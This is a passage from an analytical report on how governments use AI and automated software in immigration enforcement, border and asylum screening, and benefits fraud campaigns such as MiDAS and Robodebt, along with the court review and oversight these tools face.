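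Court records from Maine show how ICE's data about a person can reach other agencies and feed into border screening (Kimery, 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*). A mistake in an ICE file could therefore cause trouble for someone who never meets an ICE officer.

The accounts of ELITE come from three kinds of sources, which describe it quite differently.

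| | DHS inventory | Leaked ICE material | Sworn testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Criminal records such as warrants, and ICE databases | Government databases, commercial data brokers and the open internet | |
| Output | Leads with cleaned-up addresses | A map of possible targets, a file on each person and a confidence score for the address | Areas with many possible targets |
| Use | Officers check leads and share them with other offices | Officers find and select targets | Officers look for "target rich" areas |

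The leaked material includes a user guide that 404 Media obtained. According to the news site, an ICE official testified that the agency uses ELITE to find neighborhoods to raid.

These accounts may all be accurate. The inventory covers only AI, and the only AI that DHS mentions in ELITE is a commercial language model that reads addresses in criminal records. The map and the confidence score may run on ordinary software that DHS doesn't have to list. DHS began using the language model on June 7, 2025. It states that officers check the results and make enforcement decisions only after a full investigation.

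DHS's conclusion that the output is not a "principal basis" for significant action is harder to accept. An address may be almost the whole reason for sending a team to one building instead of another, even though it has no bearing on whether the government may deport someone. If the address is out of date, the team will arrive at a stranger's home. Whether DHS is right depends on whether the relevant action is the deportation or the visit, and its explanation does not cover this.

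Residents have no practical way to contest ELITE's output in advance, because nobody tells them about it. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues raise the possibility that the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act requires ICE to notify people and let them verify their data before acting against them. That argument looks difficult to win, because the act mainly covers data matching that checks eligibility for federal benefits, and it protects only citizens and permanent residents.

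### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify helps an officer identify someone face to face by photographing them with a phone. The app sends the photograph to CBP, whose face recognition software returns possible matches with names and other details. If there is no match, the officer can use the phone's camera to capture fingerprints. The app can also read identity documents, according to DHS's *Mobile Fortify*. A match may bring up past immigration judges' decisions, including any deportation order, and information about family members, according to Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrant rights group.

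ICE does not let people refuse to be photographed with its facial recognition app, and it keeps the images for 15 years even when there is no match, according to an internal privacy analysis. 404 Media obtained the analysis through a public records request, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarizes it. According to the same analysis, officers may scan people regardless of citizenship. Officers have also used the app on protesters.

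The databases behind the app contain more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) gives a figure of 250 million for the version ICE planned to offer local police. The two figures may count different things, since a frequent traveler can appear in many images, or the local version may search a smaller collection.

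The size of the collection affects how often the app is wrong. If software wrongly matches two different people with probability f, a search of N images produces on average

N × f

false matches. With 1.2 billion images and an f of one in a million, that is 1,200. With one in a billion, it is about one. Systems normally show only the closest matches, and one search may not cover every database, so these figures are not estimates of the app's error rate. They illustrate why success with a small set of photographs doesn't guarantee success with a very large one.

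The best performance figure from actual use comes from ports of entry, where face recognition identified travelers with 99 percent accuracy, according to ID Tech Wire. Conditions there are much easier than on the street, because travelers stand still in good light and an airport system can compare them with a short list of expected passengers. An officer on the street may be photographing someone who is moving or looking away.

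ICE had used the app 100,000 times by February 2026, according to a WIRED report cited by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Even if the 99 percent figure held in the field, that would mean about 1,000 errors. Some would be missed matches, which are less dangerous than matches to the wrong person. According to the same report, the app can suggest a person's identity but cannot verify it.

ICE could not provide a better figure from its own tests when DHS listed the app in January 2026. The agency had not evaluated the matching software, which CBP operates with help from the Japanese company NEC, and had not finished testing the app eight months after officers began using it. An appeal process was still in development. A 2023 DHS directive had barred officers from using a face match as the sole basis for enforcement, but the department had removed its general limits on face recognition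 before approving the app.

ICE is now extending its facial recognition app to local police who help it enforce immigration law. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a DHS document that sets out the plan, and Raw Story reports that more than 1,200 departments in 32 states are eligible. These departments can provide some of the manpower that ICE can't get from sanctuary cities or data brokers.

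### Tips from the public

ICE's tip line uses a language model supplied by Palantir. The model writes a short English summary of each tip submitted online and suggests a category from a fixed list, according to DHS. An analyst reads the summary before the details and can handle tips in urgent categories first. People accused in the tips presumably never learn what the summaries contain, so they cannot correct them.

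The tip-summary tool is probably the least worrying of the tools, because a person still examines the tip and the original remains available. But a poor summary could make a malicious tip sound credible or make a serious one easy to miss. The tip categories come from ICE's criminal investigations branch, so many tips may have nothing to do with deportation.

ICE began sorting tips this way on May 2, 2025, started using Mobile Fortify on May 20 and added ELITE on June 7. All three arrived within 36 days, before the July 2025 budget law, and Palantir supplied two of them. This timing fits political priority and existing vendors better than new funding as an explanation. It neither supports nor rules out weak court review, because review was already weak at the selection stage.

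### Contractor tracing

Skip tracing means finding people who have moved or disappeared. ICE gives its 13 contractors the names of people it wants to find, and they search using commercial records and AI-assisted research. Mackler's figures imply a ceiling of 650,000 cases a month. At that rate, the contractors could search for all of the country's estimated 11 million unauthorized immigrants in about 17 months.

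ICE could not arrest people nearly that fast. Its deportation branch made about 113,000 arrests in fiscal year 2024, according to the agency's annual report. Arrests have risen since then, but even the goal of 3,000 a day that White House adviser Stephen Miller set in May 2025 is far below the ceiling.

| Measure | Per month |
|---|---|
| Most cases that contractors could receive | 650,000 |
| Arrests at the goal of 3,000 a day | about 91,000 |
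| Average arrests, fiscal year 2024 | about 9,500 |

The contractual ceiling limits how many cases ICE can send to contractors. ICE may send fewer, and some cases will lead nowhere. But if ICE sent the maximum and contractors found everyone, ICE would have to pass over six of every seven people even if it met its arrest goal.

Officers might have more time to check these cases than the totals suggest. If ICE's 22,000 officers and agents each worked 160 hours a month and spent a tenth of that time on review, they would have about 32 minutes per case. That could be enough to confirm an address or notice that someone has legal status. A tenth would be a large share of their time, though, because many of them have other jobs and each arrest can occupy a whole team for hours.

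An officer with half an hour can check whether one file is accurate, but not whether that person should come before the other six. Software that ranks the list would largely determine that order, even if an officer carefully checked every name at the top.

### Official records and leaks

The public knows about these systems from sources of very different strength.

| System | Official records or sworn testimony | Leaks, press reports or commentary |
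|---|---|---|
| Risk Classification Assessment | Recommendations, edits and detention rates | How the public first learned of the 2017 edit |
| Hurricane Score | Type of model, output, dates and lack of appeal | Use of the monitoring level as an input |
| ImmigrationOS | The contract and its stated functions | |
| ELITE | Address extraction; use to find areas with many targets | The map, personal files and confidence score |
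| Mobile Fortify | How it works, retention of images, no right to refuse | Number of scans and size of the databases |
| Tip processing | Purpose, supplier and start date | |
| Contractor tracing | The contracts | How contractors use AI |

The leaked ELITE guide is more credible than an anonymous claim because an official later supported its central point in testimony. But leaks are not a representative sample. People are more likely to leak documents that alarm them, and reporters are more likely to write about those documents, so a manual for a tool that worked well would probably be neither leaked nor reported on.

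Official records are most complete for the Risk Classification Assessment, which is used at the decision stage, where detainees could sue. The government's description of ELITE, which is used at the selection stage, leaves out the features that matter most to the people living at the addresses. This supports the visibility part of the consequence claim, but it is not evidence that ICE used ELITE unlawfully.

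### The government's case

DHS argues that these tools help officers do work they would have to do anyway. Mobile Fortify combines the database searches an officer may have to run to identify someone without documents, and DHS lists victim protection as well as enforcement among the app's purposes. A correct match can quickly clear a person whom officers would otherwise hold while checking their identity. ELITE saves officers from copying addresses out of old records by hand, and Hurricane Score gave them a consistent way to review thousands of cases.

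The department also maintains that people remain in charge. A spokesperson told the Associated Press in 2024 that DHS does not use AI outputs as "the sole basis for any law enforcement action or denial of benefits". In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 11,754 people whom its detention software had recommended detaining, only about 3 percent of such recommendations.

The legal duty to enforce immigration law is a stronger argument for using software to locate people than convenience is. Federal law directs the government to remove most people within 90 days of a final removal order and requires it to detain people with certain convictions. Many people with final orders have moved, and an agency cannot carry out the law unless it can find them. Critics who object to any efficient way of locating them are objecting to the law rather than to the software.

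This argument works well for tracing someone whom a judge has ordered removed. It is weaker for mapping neighborhoods where people without legal status may live, or for scanning a stranger's face to find out whether there is a reason to arrest them. The statute also largely leaves the executive to decide whom to pursue first. In United States v. Texas (2023), the Supreme Court held that states could not sue to force the government to make more immigration arrests, partly because presidents have long had discretion over whom to pursue with limited resources. The duty to enforce the law therefore helps justify keeping a list of people to find, but it doesn't determine how to rank them.

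## Documented systems in border, visa and asylum screening

ICE has to search for the people it wants to deport, but millions of people come to border, visa and asylum officials each year with a booking or form that software can read in advance. A screening tool compares this information with other records and sorts the cases, for example into quick approvals, ordinary checks and close inspections. Officers may already know how the tool sorted a case when they open the file.

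Several countries use such tools, and their courts differ widely in how much they review border and visa decisions. This makes screening a better test of the causal claim than arrests and detention, for which the best records come only from the United States.

### Airline passengers in the United States and Europe

The US Customs Service built the Automated Targeting System for cargo in the 1990s, and CBP took it over when the government created the agency in 2003. The system also came to cover travelers, which most people learned only from a government notice in November 2006. Airlines send CBP the booking and passport details of everyone flying to the United States, and the system compares them with law enforcement and intelligence records "using risk-based scenarios and assessments", according to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017). Just Security,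 an online law journal, explains that officials turn police data, classified intelligence and patterns of suspicious activity into rules. A rule might pick out people who paid cash for a one-way ticket on a route that drug couriers use. Officers can take those people aside when they land.

Such a rule can be useful and still be wrong about almost everyone it picks out. Suppose that 1 traveler in 10,000 is smuggling drugs, and that a rule flags 90 percent of smugglers and 1 percent of everyone else. The share of flagged travelers who are smugglers is then

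(0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999)

or about 0.9 percent. More than 99 in every 100 flagged travelers are innocent, but officers who search them will find smugglers about 90 times as often as officers who search at random. Because of the border search exception, judges rarely have a reason to ask how accurate the rule is.

CBP may also stop the same innocent travelers repeatedly. EPIC, a US privacy group, objects on its page *Automated Targeting System* that federal guidance let agencies consider race and nationality in immigration work while forbidding this in ordinary traffic stops. A traveler whom CBP stops on every trip has little chance of proving that race or nationality is the reason.

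Most of the safeguards are internal. CBP also uses language software to search social media for reasons to refuse someone entry. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) classifies this use as high-impact and states that an officer verifies the results. But the department can reverse that classification. FedScoop found that when CBP's identity app for travelers lost its high-impact label in July 2026, CBP also deleted its description of the app's safeguards.

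European governments screen the same kind of booking records under a 2016 directive. In 2022, in a case brought by the Belgian group Ligue des droits humains, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive but read it narrowly. Governments may use the records against terrorism and serious crime, but not for general immigration control. They may compare passengers with criteria that officials set in advance, but may not let a machine-learning system change those criteria by itself, and a person must check every match. One of the court's reasons was that people cannot effectively challenge a flag if nobody can tell why the program produced it.

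This is close to the comparison needed to test the causal claim, since the data are nearly the same in Europe and the United States but review is stronger in Europe. Stronger review clearly changed which techniques European governments may use, but it did not stop them from screening passengers. They started later than the United States, but the attacks of September 11, 2001 gave Washington a reason to hurry that was unrelated to courts.

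### Asylum stories that resemble each other

People who apply to USCIS for asylum explain in writing why they fear persecution. The agency's Asylum Text Analytics tool scans these narratives for wording that recurs in other applications. *Automating Deportation* (Mao, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reports that an official description calls the target "plagiarism-based fraud". The agency has not published the code or explained how similar a narrative must be to others before the tool flags it.

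Alma, a company that handles visa applications, points to an inventory entry for a "sentence similarity" model that USCIS's asylum staff use. Models of this kind usually turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measure how closely two lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 for identical sentences and lower for sentences that have less in common. This can reveal a copied story even after someone has changed the names and dates. According to Mackler, the USCIS tool also monitors lawyers and application preparers as a network, so it can link many similar filings to one office.

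An officer who reads one file at a time could easily miss statements repeated across asylum applications. In New York, prosecutors had charged 30 people in a set of immigration fraud schemes by March 2014. According to GAO, USCIS had granted asylum 829 times, and immigration courts 3,709 times, to applicants connected with the accused lawyers and preparers. Not all of these applicants had necessarily lied. USCIS kept applications on paper and could not search the statements for repetition. GAO recommended tools for detecting patterns of fraud, and DHS agreed.

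The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found errors in 40 percent of a sample of asylum files from Afghan evacuees, including missed aliases and missing security checks, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DHS Watchdog Finds 40 Percent Error Rate in Afghan Evacuee Asylum Files* (2026). The asylum backlog has grown from about 106,000 applicants in September 2015 to more than 1.4 million cases.

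GAO, which works for Congress and helps it check the executive, had asked for this kind of tool years before USCIS announced it. USCIS therefore more likely adopted the tool to handle its caseload than to avoid the courts. Weak outside scrutiny better explains how USCIS introduced it. Mackler found in records from a lawsuit that USCIS extended the tool nationwide before anyone had approved the privacy impact assessment that a 2002 statute requires.

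The size of the backlog also makes false matches more likely. A pool of n applications contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about a trillion for 1.4 million cases. Even if two honest stories looked copied by coincidence only once in 100 million comparisons, the tool would flag about 10,000 honest pairs.

Honest asylum applications can resemble each other because people who flee the same militia have similar things to describe and may share a translator. Rud (2023), in *Asylum Text Analytics as an Algorithmic Silver Bullet*, draws on 17 months of fieldwork with a group that helps asylum seekers fill in their forms, and points out that volunteers, lawyers and interpreters all influence the wording. He also cites a former USCIS technology chief, who said the agency's software could flag applicants whose stories "don't align". One Afghan woman at the group's clinics said at different times that her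 son's kidnappers had held him for fifteen days and for a month. An applicant could thus attract suspicion both for sounding too much like other people and for being inconsistent.

Mao and colleagues add that plagiarism detectors in schools have wrongly flagged people who write English as a second language. The asylum tool may work quite differently, so those errors are not evidence that it fails, but they are a reason to test it on such writers and publish the results.

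USCIS does not tell applicants about a flag, though sometimes the applicant could best explain it. In October 2026, a court in Florida sentenced six people over a scheme in which a sham immigration business filed boilerplate asylum claims without its clients' knowledge and locked them out of their online accounts, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Highlights Asylum Fraud Prosecutions, Warns Fraudsters Face Felony Charges* (2026). Text matching is well suited to finding such claims, but it would flag the clients, who were victims of the fraud and might have first learned of it from an agency letter.

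Applicants now have fewer chances to find out whether a text match affected their case. A rule that took effect on July 28, 2026 lets officers send some cases to immigration court without an interview, and the letter explaining the referral no longer has to assess the applicant's credibility. If a text match contributed to the referral, the applicant might not learn about it from an interview or the letter. USCIS (2026) estimates that the rule could affect up to 444,724 pending cases, or 31 percent of the backlog. USCIS says that an officer still reads the file and that people with weak claims will get a final answer sooner. The immigration judge also considers the claim afresh, which is a real safeguard, although the judge may know no more about the match than the applicant does.

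The public learned about the tool slowly. Rud traces official hints to 2019 and the announcement to August 2022. According to Mao and colleagues, DHS removed some USCIS tools from its public list in November 2023, then restored them without explanation after a researcher asked about them. In December 2024, the advocacy group Refugees International publicized a lawsuit over the tool's records and complained that DHS had listed the tool inconsistently over the previous two years.

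The Home Office, Britain's immigration ministry, uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the digital rights organization Open Rights Group. One tool summarizes the person's case and the other searches policy documents. The Home Office does not tell claimants that it uses them. Its experts checked 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July, and spot checks found a higher error rate than the pilot had. People whose asylum claims fail in Britain can generally appeal to an independent tribunal, so the causal claim would predict more caution there, but the right of appeal evidently did not keep AI out of these decisions. It also gives limited protection against a bad summary, because a claimant who doesn't know the summary exists won't ask what it left out.

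### Two British enforcement tools

The Home Office has also used software to sort visa applicants and to suggest whom to deport, and outside challenges to the two tools had very different results.

The UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications from 2015, according to Personnel Today. Computer Weekly (2020) reported that the tool rated each applicant red, yellow or green, and that the Home Office admitted having a list of higher-risk countries but would not publish it. In June 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, asked the High Court to find the tool unlawful. Its barristers at Monckton Chambers (2020) argued that the tool discriminated by race and was self-reinforcing, because officials were more likely to refuse people from listed countries and the Home Office then used the high refusal rate to justify keeping those countries listed.

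On August 3, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool "pending a redesign", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). HuffPost UK noted that the Home Office stopped using it four days later, while rejecting the claim of racial discrimination. The charity might have lost in court, because the Equality Act lets ministers authorize some differences in treatment by nationality in immigration decisions.

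The lawsuit ended the Home Office's use of its visa algorithm within about two months, while no case has ended CBP's passenger targeting. But the algorithm had by then been sorting applicants for five years. *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) notes that the Home Office gave way without a court decision, so no judge said what a lawful replacement would look like.

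The second tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), was already running by then. It recommends people for particular immigration decisions or enforcement actions. Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year on information requests and a complaint to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, before the Home Office explained how the tool worked. The Home Office still would not specify which actions the tool recommends, and the regulator upheld the remaining redactions.

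Training documents show that officials can reject IPIC's recommendation but must explain why in writing, while accepting it requires no explanation, according to EIN, a British immigration law website. Requiring reasons for an override is sensible if the aim is consistency, but requiring none for acceptance makes agreement the quicker choice for anyone with a long list of cases, so the software can influence officials without binding them.

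The government defends IPIC as a way to help caseworkers decide what to do first. About 41,000 people were subject to removal action when Eastern Eye (2024) described the system, so officials need some way to order the cases. The Home Office told the regulator that IPIC is part of its "Business Rules programme", which suggests that at least part of it follows fixed rules, although campaigners and newspapers call it AI.

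Privacy International filed a further complaint with the regulator in August 2025, which Computer Weekly reported could lead to a ban. An earlier complaint about GPS tags suggests how long this one may take. The regulator began discussing the Home Office's plan to tag up to 600 migrants in August 2022, and announced in March 2024 that the ministry had not properly assessed the risks to privacy (ICO, 2024). The finding was clearly against the government, but it took 19 months, and the pilot had finished by then.

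### Visa triage in Canada

In 2018, Canada's immigration department began using a predictive model to sort visitor visa applications from China and India by complexity, and in 2022 it extended this to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. For the simplest applications, the software approves the person's eligibility, and an officer then checks only for other reasons to keep them out, such as a criminal record. Officers assess all the other applications themselves, and the software cannot refuse anyone.

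The prospect of lawsuits may be one reason Canada automated visa approvals and left refusals to people. An applicant abroad who is refused a Canadian visa can ask the Federal Court for permission to challenge the decision, whereas American courts almost never review a consular officer's refusal. Applicants have no reason to sue over an approval, so a department that expected lawsuits would have good reason to automate only approvals. But approvals are also easier to automate, and a wrong approval does less harm to the applicant than a wrong refusal, so a careful department might have made the same choice without the threat of lawsuits.

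The department's other well-known tool, Chinook, copies details from many applications into a spreadsheet so that an officer can work through them quickly, and it offers standard wording for refusals. The department says Chinook is not AI. It introduced the tool in 2018, but most immigration lawyers learned how it worked only in 2021, when an official described it in an affidavit for Ocran v. Canada.

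The Federal Court has paid little attention to the software itself. In Haghshenas v. Canada (2023), a man denied a work permit objected to the use of Chinook and AI. The judge accepted that AI had helped to assemble the material, but held that an officer had made the decision and that the court only had to ask whether that decision was reasonable. The court does examine the reasons officers give. In Patel v. Canada (2020), it held that a heavy workload does not excuse an officer from responding to an applicant's evidence. Because the department must be able to defend each refusal but rarely the tool that helped to produce it, a fault that slightly affects thousands of applications could persist under this kind of review for a long time.

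Frankel, a law professor, argues in *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World* (2025) that AI could help eligible immigrants get visas and other benefits on time, especially as the US government loses staff, and complains that DHS has instead concentrated on using it for enforcement. The Canadian model supports part of this argument by showing that a government can use the same technique for approvals. Frankel also hopes that software will protect routine decisions from political interference, which is harder to believe after ICE quietly changed its detention software.

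### Catch and Revoke

In March 2025 the US State Department began Catch and Revoke, a program that uses AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. The department can then cancel those students' visas. Mackler describes the arrest of Mahmoud Khalil, a pro-Palestinian activist at Columbia University, as an early test of the program. But Khalil was a permanent resident and already well known, so officials would not have needed a search of student visa holders to find him.

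It is uncertain how much of the work AI does. Democracy Forward, a legal organization, sued after the State Department failed to produce records requested as early as March 2025. In a separate lawsuit by university teachers, an ICE official testified that analysts had worked through a list of more than 5,000 people, most of whom they found on Canary Mission, a website that profiles pro-Palestinian activists, which people can do without AI. The program may use both AI and manual review, but the sworn evidence supports manual review.

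Errors would be harder to detect with the AI method than with passenger targeting. Officers who search a suspected smuggler's bags soon find out whether the targeting rule was right. Whether a post supports Hamas, or only criticizes Israel or quotes someone else, is a matter of interpretation, and no later event shows that the program classified it wrongly. Error counts will also leave out students who delete their posts to be safe.

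Of the programs here, this one best fits the idea that the government uses AI where judicial review is weakest. The statute lets the State Department revoke a visa at any time, and it bars courts from reviewing the revocation unless the revocation is the only ground for deporting the person. Universities and students have still brought constitutional challenges. But the bar on review had been in place for two decades, and the president had promised to deport foreign students who took part in pro-Palestinian protests, so political priority explains the program's timing at least as well as weak judicial review does.

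Weak court review does not guarantee that an agency will adopt a screening system. In 2017 ICE wanted software that would predict which visa applicants would commit crimes or contribute to society. More than 50 computer scientists and other experts wrote that no program could do this reliably. ICE dropped the idea in 2018 without any court involvement and planned to hire people to do the vetting instead.

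### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for these tools in advance of any lawsuit. It classes four kinds of migration software as high-risk: lie detectors, tools that assess the risk a traveler poses, tools that help officials examine visa, asylum and residence applications, and tools that identify people, except those that only check travel documents. Suppliers must test high-risk systems, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public authorities that use these systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights.

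Two of the provisions would matter greatly in the American cases. A supplier can avoid the high-risk label if its system only does preparatory work for a human decision and does not profile people. DHS has exempted targeting software by arguing that an officer decides later, which would be much harder to argue in Europe. The act also requires authorities, with exceptions for law enforcement, to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them. USCIS does not do this for asylum text matching.

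Secrecy weakens these rules. Suppliers and authorities must register most high-risk systems in a public database, but those for migration, asylum and border control are listed in a restricted section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see. An official supervisor could use the database to find out about a tool like IPIC without spending a year on information requests, but a refugee's lawyer could not.

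The act's main duties for high-risk migration tools will also start later than planned. Amendments in 2026, known as the digital omnibus, moved the start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The Commission had argued that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. Systems that public authorities are already using before the duties begin generally have until August 2, 2030 to comply. For AI in the EU's large shared databases, the deadline is December 31, 2030 if the AI is in service before August 2, 2027. These databases hold asylum seekers' fingerprints, visa records, and the entries and exits of foreign travelers. One of them, ETIAS, is designed to compare visa-free travelers with risk indicators before they set out, so some of the most far-reaching screening in Europe could run for years before the act applies to it.

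### How much difference review made

The table compares the tools by the review available to the person affected and by what that review has achieved.

| Tool | Court review of the resulting decision | In use from | Effect of outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US passenger targeting | Almost none | 1990s, for cargo first | No visible effect |
| EU passenger screening | National courts and the EU's Court of Justice | About 2018 in most countries | Reshaped in 2022 |
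| US asylum text matching | A judge hears the claim afresh | By 2022 | Revealed through a records lawsuit |
| UK visa streaming | Judicial review | 2015 | Withdrawn in 2020 |
| UK IPIC | Judicial review | 2019–2020 | Partly revealed |
| Canadian visa triage | Federal Court, with permission | 2018 | Possibly limited to approvals from the start |
| US Catch and Revoke | Mostly barred by statute | 2025 | Constitutional challenges |

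No court in these cases stopped a government from introducing a screening tool. Britain was sorting visa applications by 2015 and Canada by 2018, although applicants in both countries could go to court. This counts against the strong causal claim that agencies choose AI because nobody can sue them. The evidence is better for a weaker version. Where judges could examine the decision, governments sometimes had to give up a tool or accept limits on it, while CBP has developed its passenger targeting for more than two decades with hardly any interference.

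However, the table includes only tools that governments used. A fair test of whether strong review prevents adoption would also need the proposals they rejected. If strong review led a ministry's lawyers to warn that a program would not survive in court, and officials dropped it, there would probably be no public record. ICE's vetting project is on record because the agency had already invited companies to discuss it.

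This section is also skewed towards the United States, Britain, Canada and the EU, where information laws, active courts and campaign groups with lawyers help bring screening tools to light. IPIC would look like a minor case-management system if Privacy International had given up after the first refusal. Governments that face little review at home may use far more screening software than any of these, but they publish the least about it.

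## Documented systems in benefits fraud enforcement

Benefits agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands used software in campaigns against fraud and overpayment, and together demanded money from several hundred thousand people, many of whom owed nothing or had made an honest mistake. American welfare recipients have had a right to a hearing since Goldberg v. Kelly, and benefit claimants in Australia and the Netherlands can appeal to tribunals or courts. The possibility of having to defend decisions before a judge did not make the agencies careful enough about automation to prevent these failures.

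### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS in October 2013. The system cost $47 million and replaced one that was thirty years old. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that the agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly everyone who investigated fraud.

The program searched up to six years of records for people whose reported earnings did not match their employers' reports. It spread each person's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and truthfully reported no earnings afterwards would therefore seem to have hidden income. The program then posted a questionnaire to the person's online account and gave them ten days to reply. Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits long before and had no reason to log in. Failing to reply or choosing certain multiple-choice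 answers led to a finding of fraud, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court ruling.

The agency demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds. Gilman reports that the agency's income from penalties rose from $3 million a year to $69 million.

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits for about six months after his job ended, until March 2014. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told him he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September, after reviewing the information he had sent, it declared its findings "null and void" and later returned his money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

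The best-known statistic about MiDAS is that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong. The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), an earlier ruling in the same case, attributes this figure to the state's auditor general. But Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported at the time that the agency itself, with the US Department of Labor, had reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965. In August 2017 the agency finished reviewing all the cases that nobody had appealed. The table gives the results from Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

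| Who made the original finding | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

Most of the reversals involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. In these cases, MiDAS often identified a real overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud, which triggered the penalty. The agency reversed a smaller share of the findings that investigators had worked on, which suggests that they caught some mistakes, but the two groups of cases may have differed to begin with. The agency still reversed nearly half of those findings.

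Claimants could appeal to the agency itself, then to an administrative law judge, a state commission and finally a court. They appealed in 4,955 cases, or about 7 percent of the total. According to Gilman, the agency often sent its letters to the wrong address and left more than 90 percent of calls to its help line unanswered. She also cites newspaper reports that agency managers complained about administrative law judges who criticized MiDAS, and that a senior official then pressured those judges.

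Some of the most damaging descriptions of MiDAS come from the plaintiffs' complaint, which the Sixth Circuit had to accept as true in 2019. In 2023, after both sides produced evidence, the same court found that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took anything from them. The court granted two supervisors immunity because no precedent had clearly prohibited what they did, and it did not decide whether the notices met constitutional standards.

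The agency turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, 22 months after launch. Gilman attributes this to pressure from the federal government, a class action, press coverage and public anger. In April 2016, state auditors found that the agency still needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency's director lost her post in January 2017. Later that year, the legislature required human involvement in fraud decisions.

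Repayment took longer. By February 2019 the state had refunded $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019), an average of about $520 each. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in Bauserman's case that people could sue the state for damages over due process violations. The case ended with a $20 million settlement in 2024. By then many of the accused had gone bankrupt. Gilman gives the number as more than 1,000 in one place and more than 11,000 in another.

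### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Department of Human Services began the scheme now known as Robodebt in 2015 and automated most of it the following year. The department had long compared tax records with the income that benefit recipients reported, but its staff had usually asked employers for details before raising a debt. Under Robodebt it told people to explain any difference themselves, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. If they could not, or did not reply, the program used an average of the income in their tax records. The number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week at the scheme's height.

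An invented example shows the error. Mia earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. The program spreads her income over the whole year:

A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. On an income of A$1,000, Mia would be entitled to

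A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$50

She received A$500, so the program calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights. It bills her for A$5,850 when she owes nothing. The method is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and people who need unemployment benefits are particularly unlikely to have such steady earnings.

Australian law based entitlement on what people earned each fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt. A royal commission led by former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned of this problem in 2014, before the scheme began. It also found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejects that finding.

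Appeals exposed the flaw in March 2017, when Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. He decided several more cases the same way, and the department did not appeal. Decisions at that level were unpublished and were not binding in other cases, so the department could accept each loss and keep billing everyone else. An appeal would have risked a public ruling against the whole scheme.

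Legal aid lawyers took the question to the Federal Court. In November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. Days later, it conceded that the debt of one claimant, Deanna Amato, was unlawful. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million to the refunds. In September 2025, after the royal commission had revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

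### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which administers the country's childcare benefits, introduced a model that gave each application a risk score, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones. The country's data protection regulator found in 2020 that the model had used Dutch citizenship as an indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Gilman cites a finding that the authority was 3.52 times as likely to single out people of foreign descent for fraud checks.

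Officials made a high score much more harmful by interpreting the law as all or nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove paying the last €200 of their own share might have to repay the full €10,000. Officials also stopped payments to entire groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency the parents used. A parliamentary inquiry criticized the attitude behind this, an "assumption that eighty percent of the recipients were fraudsters" (quoted in Gilman).

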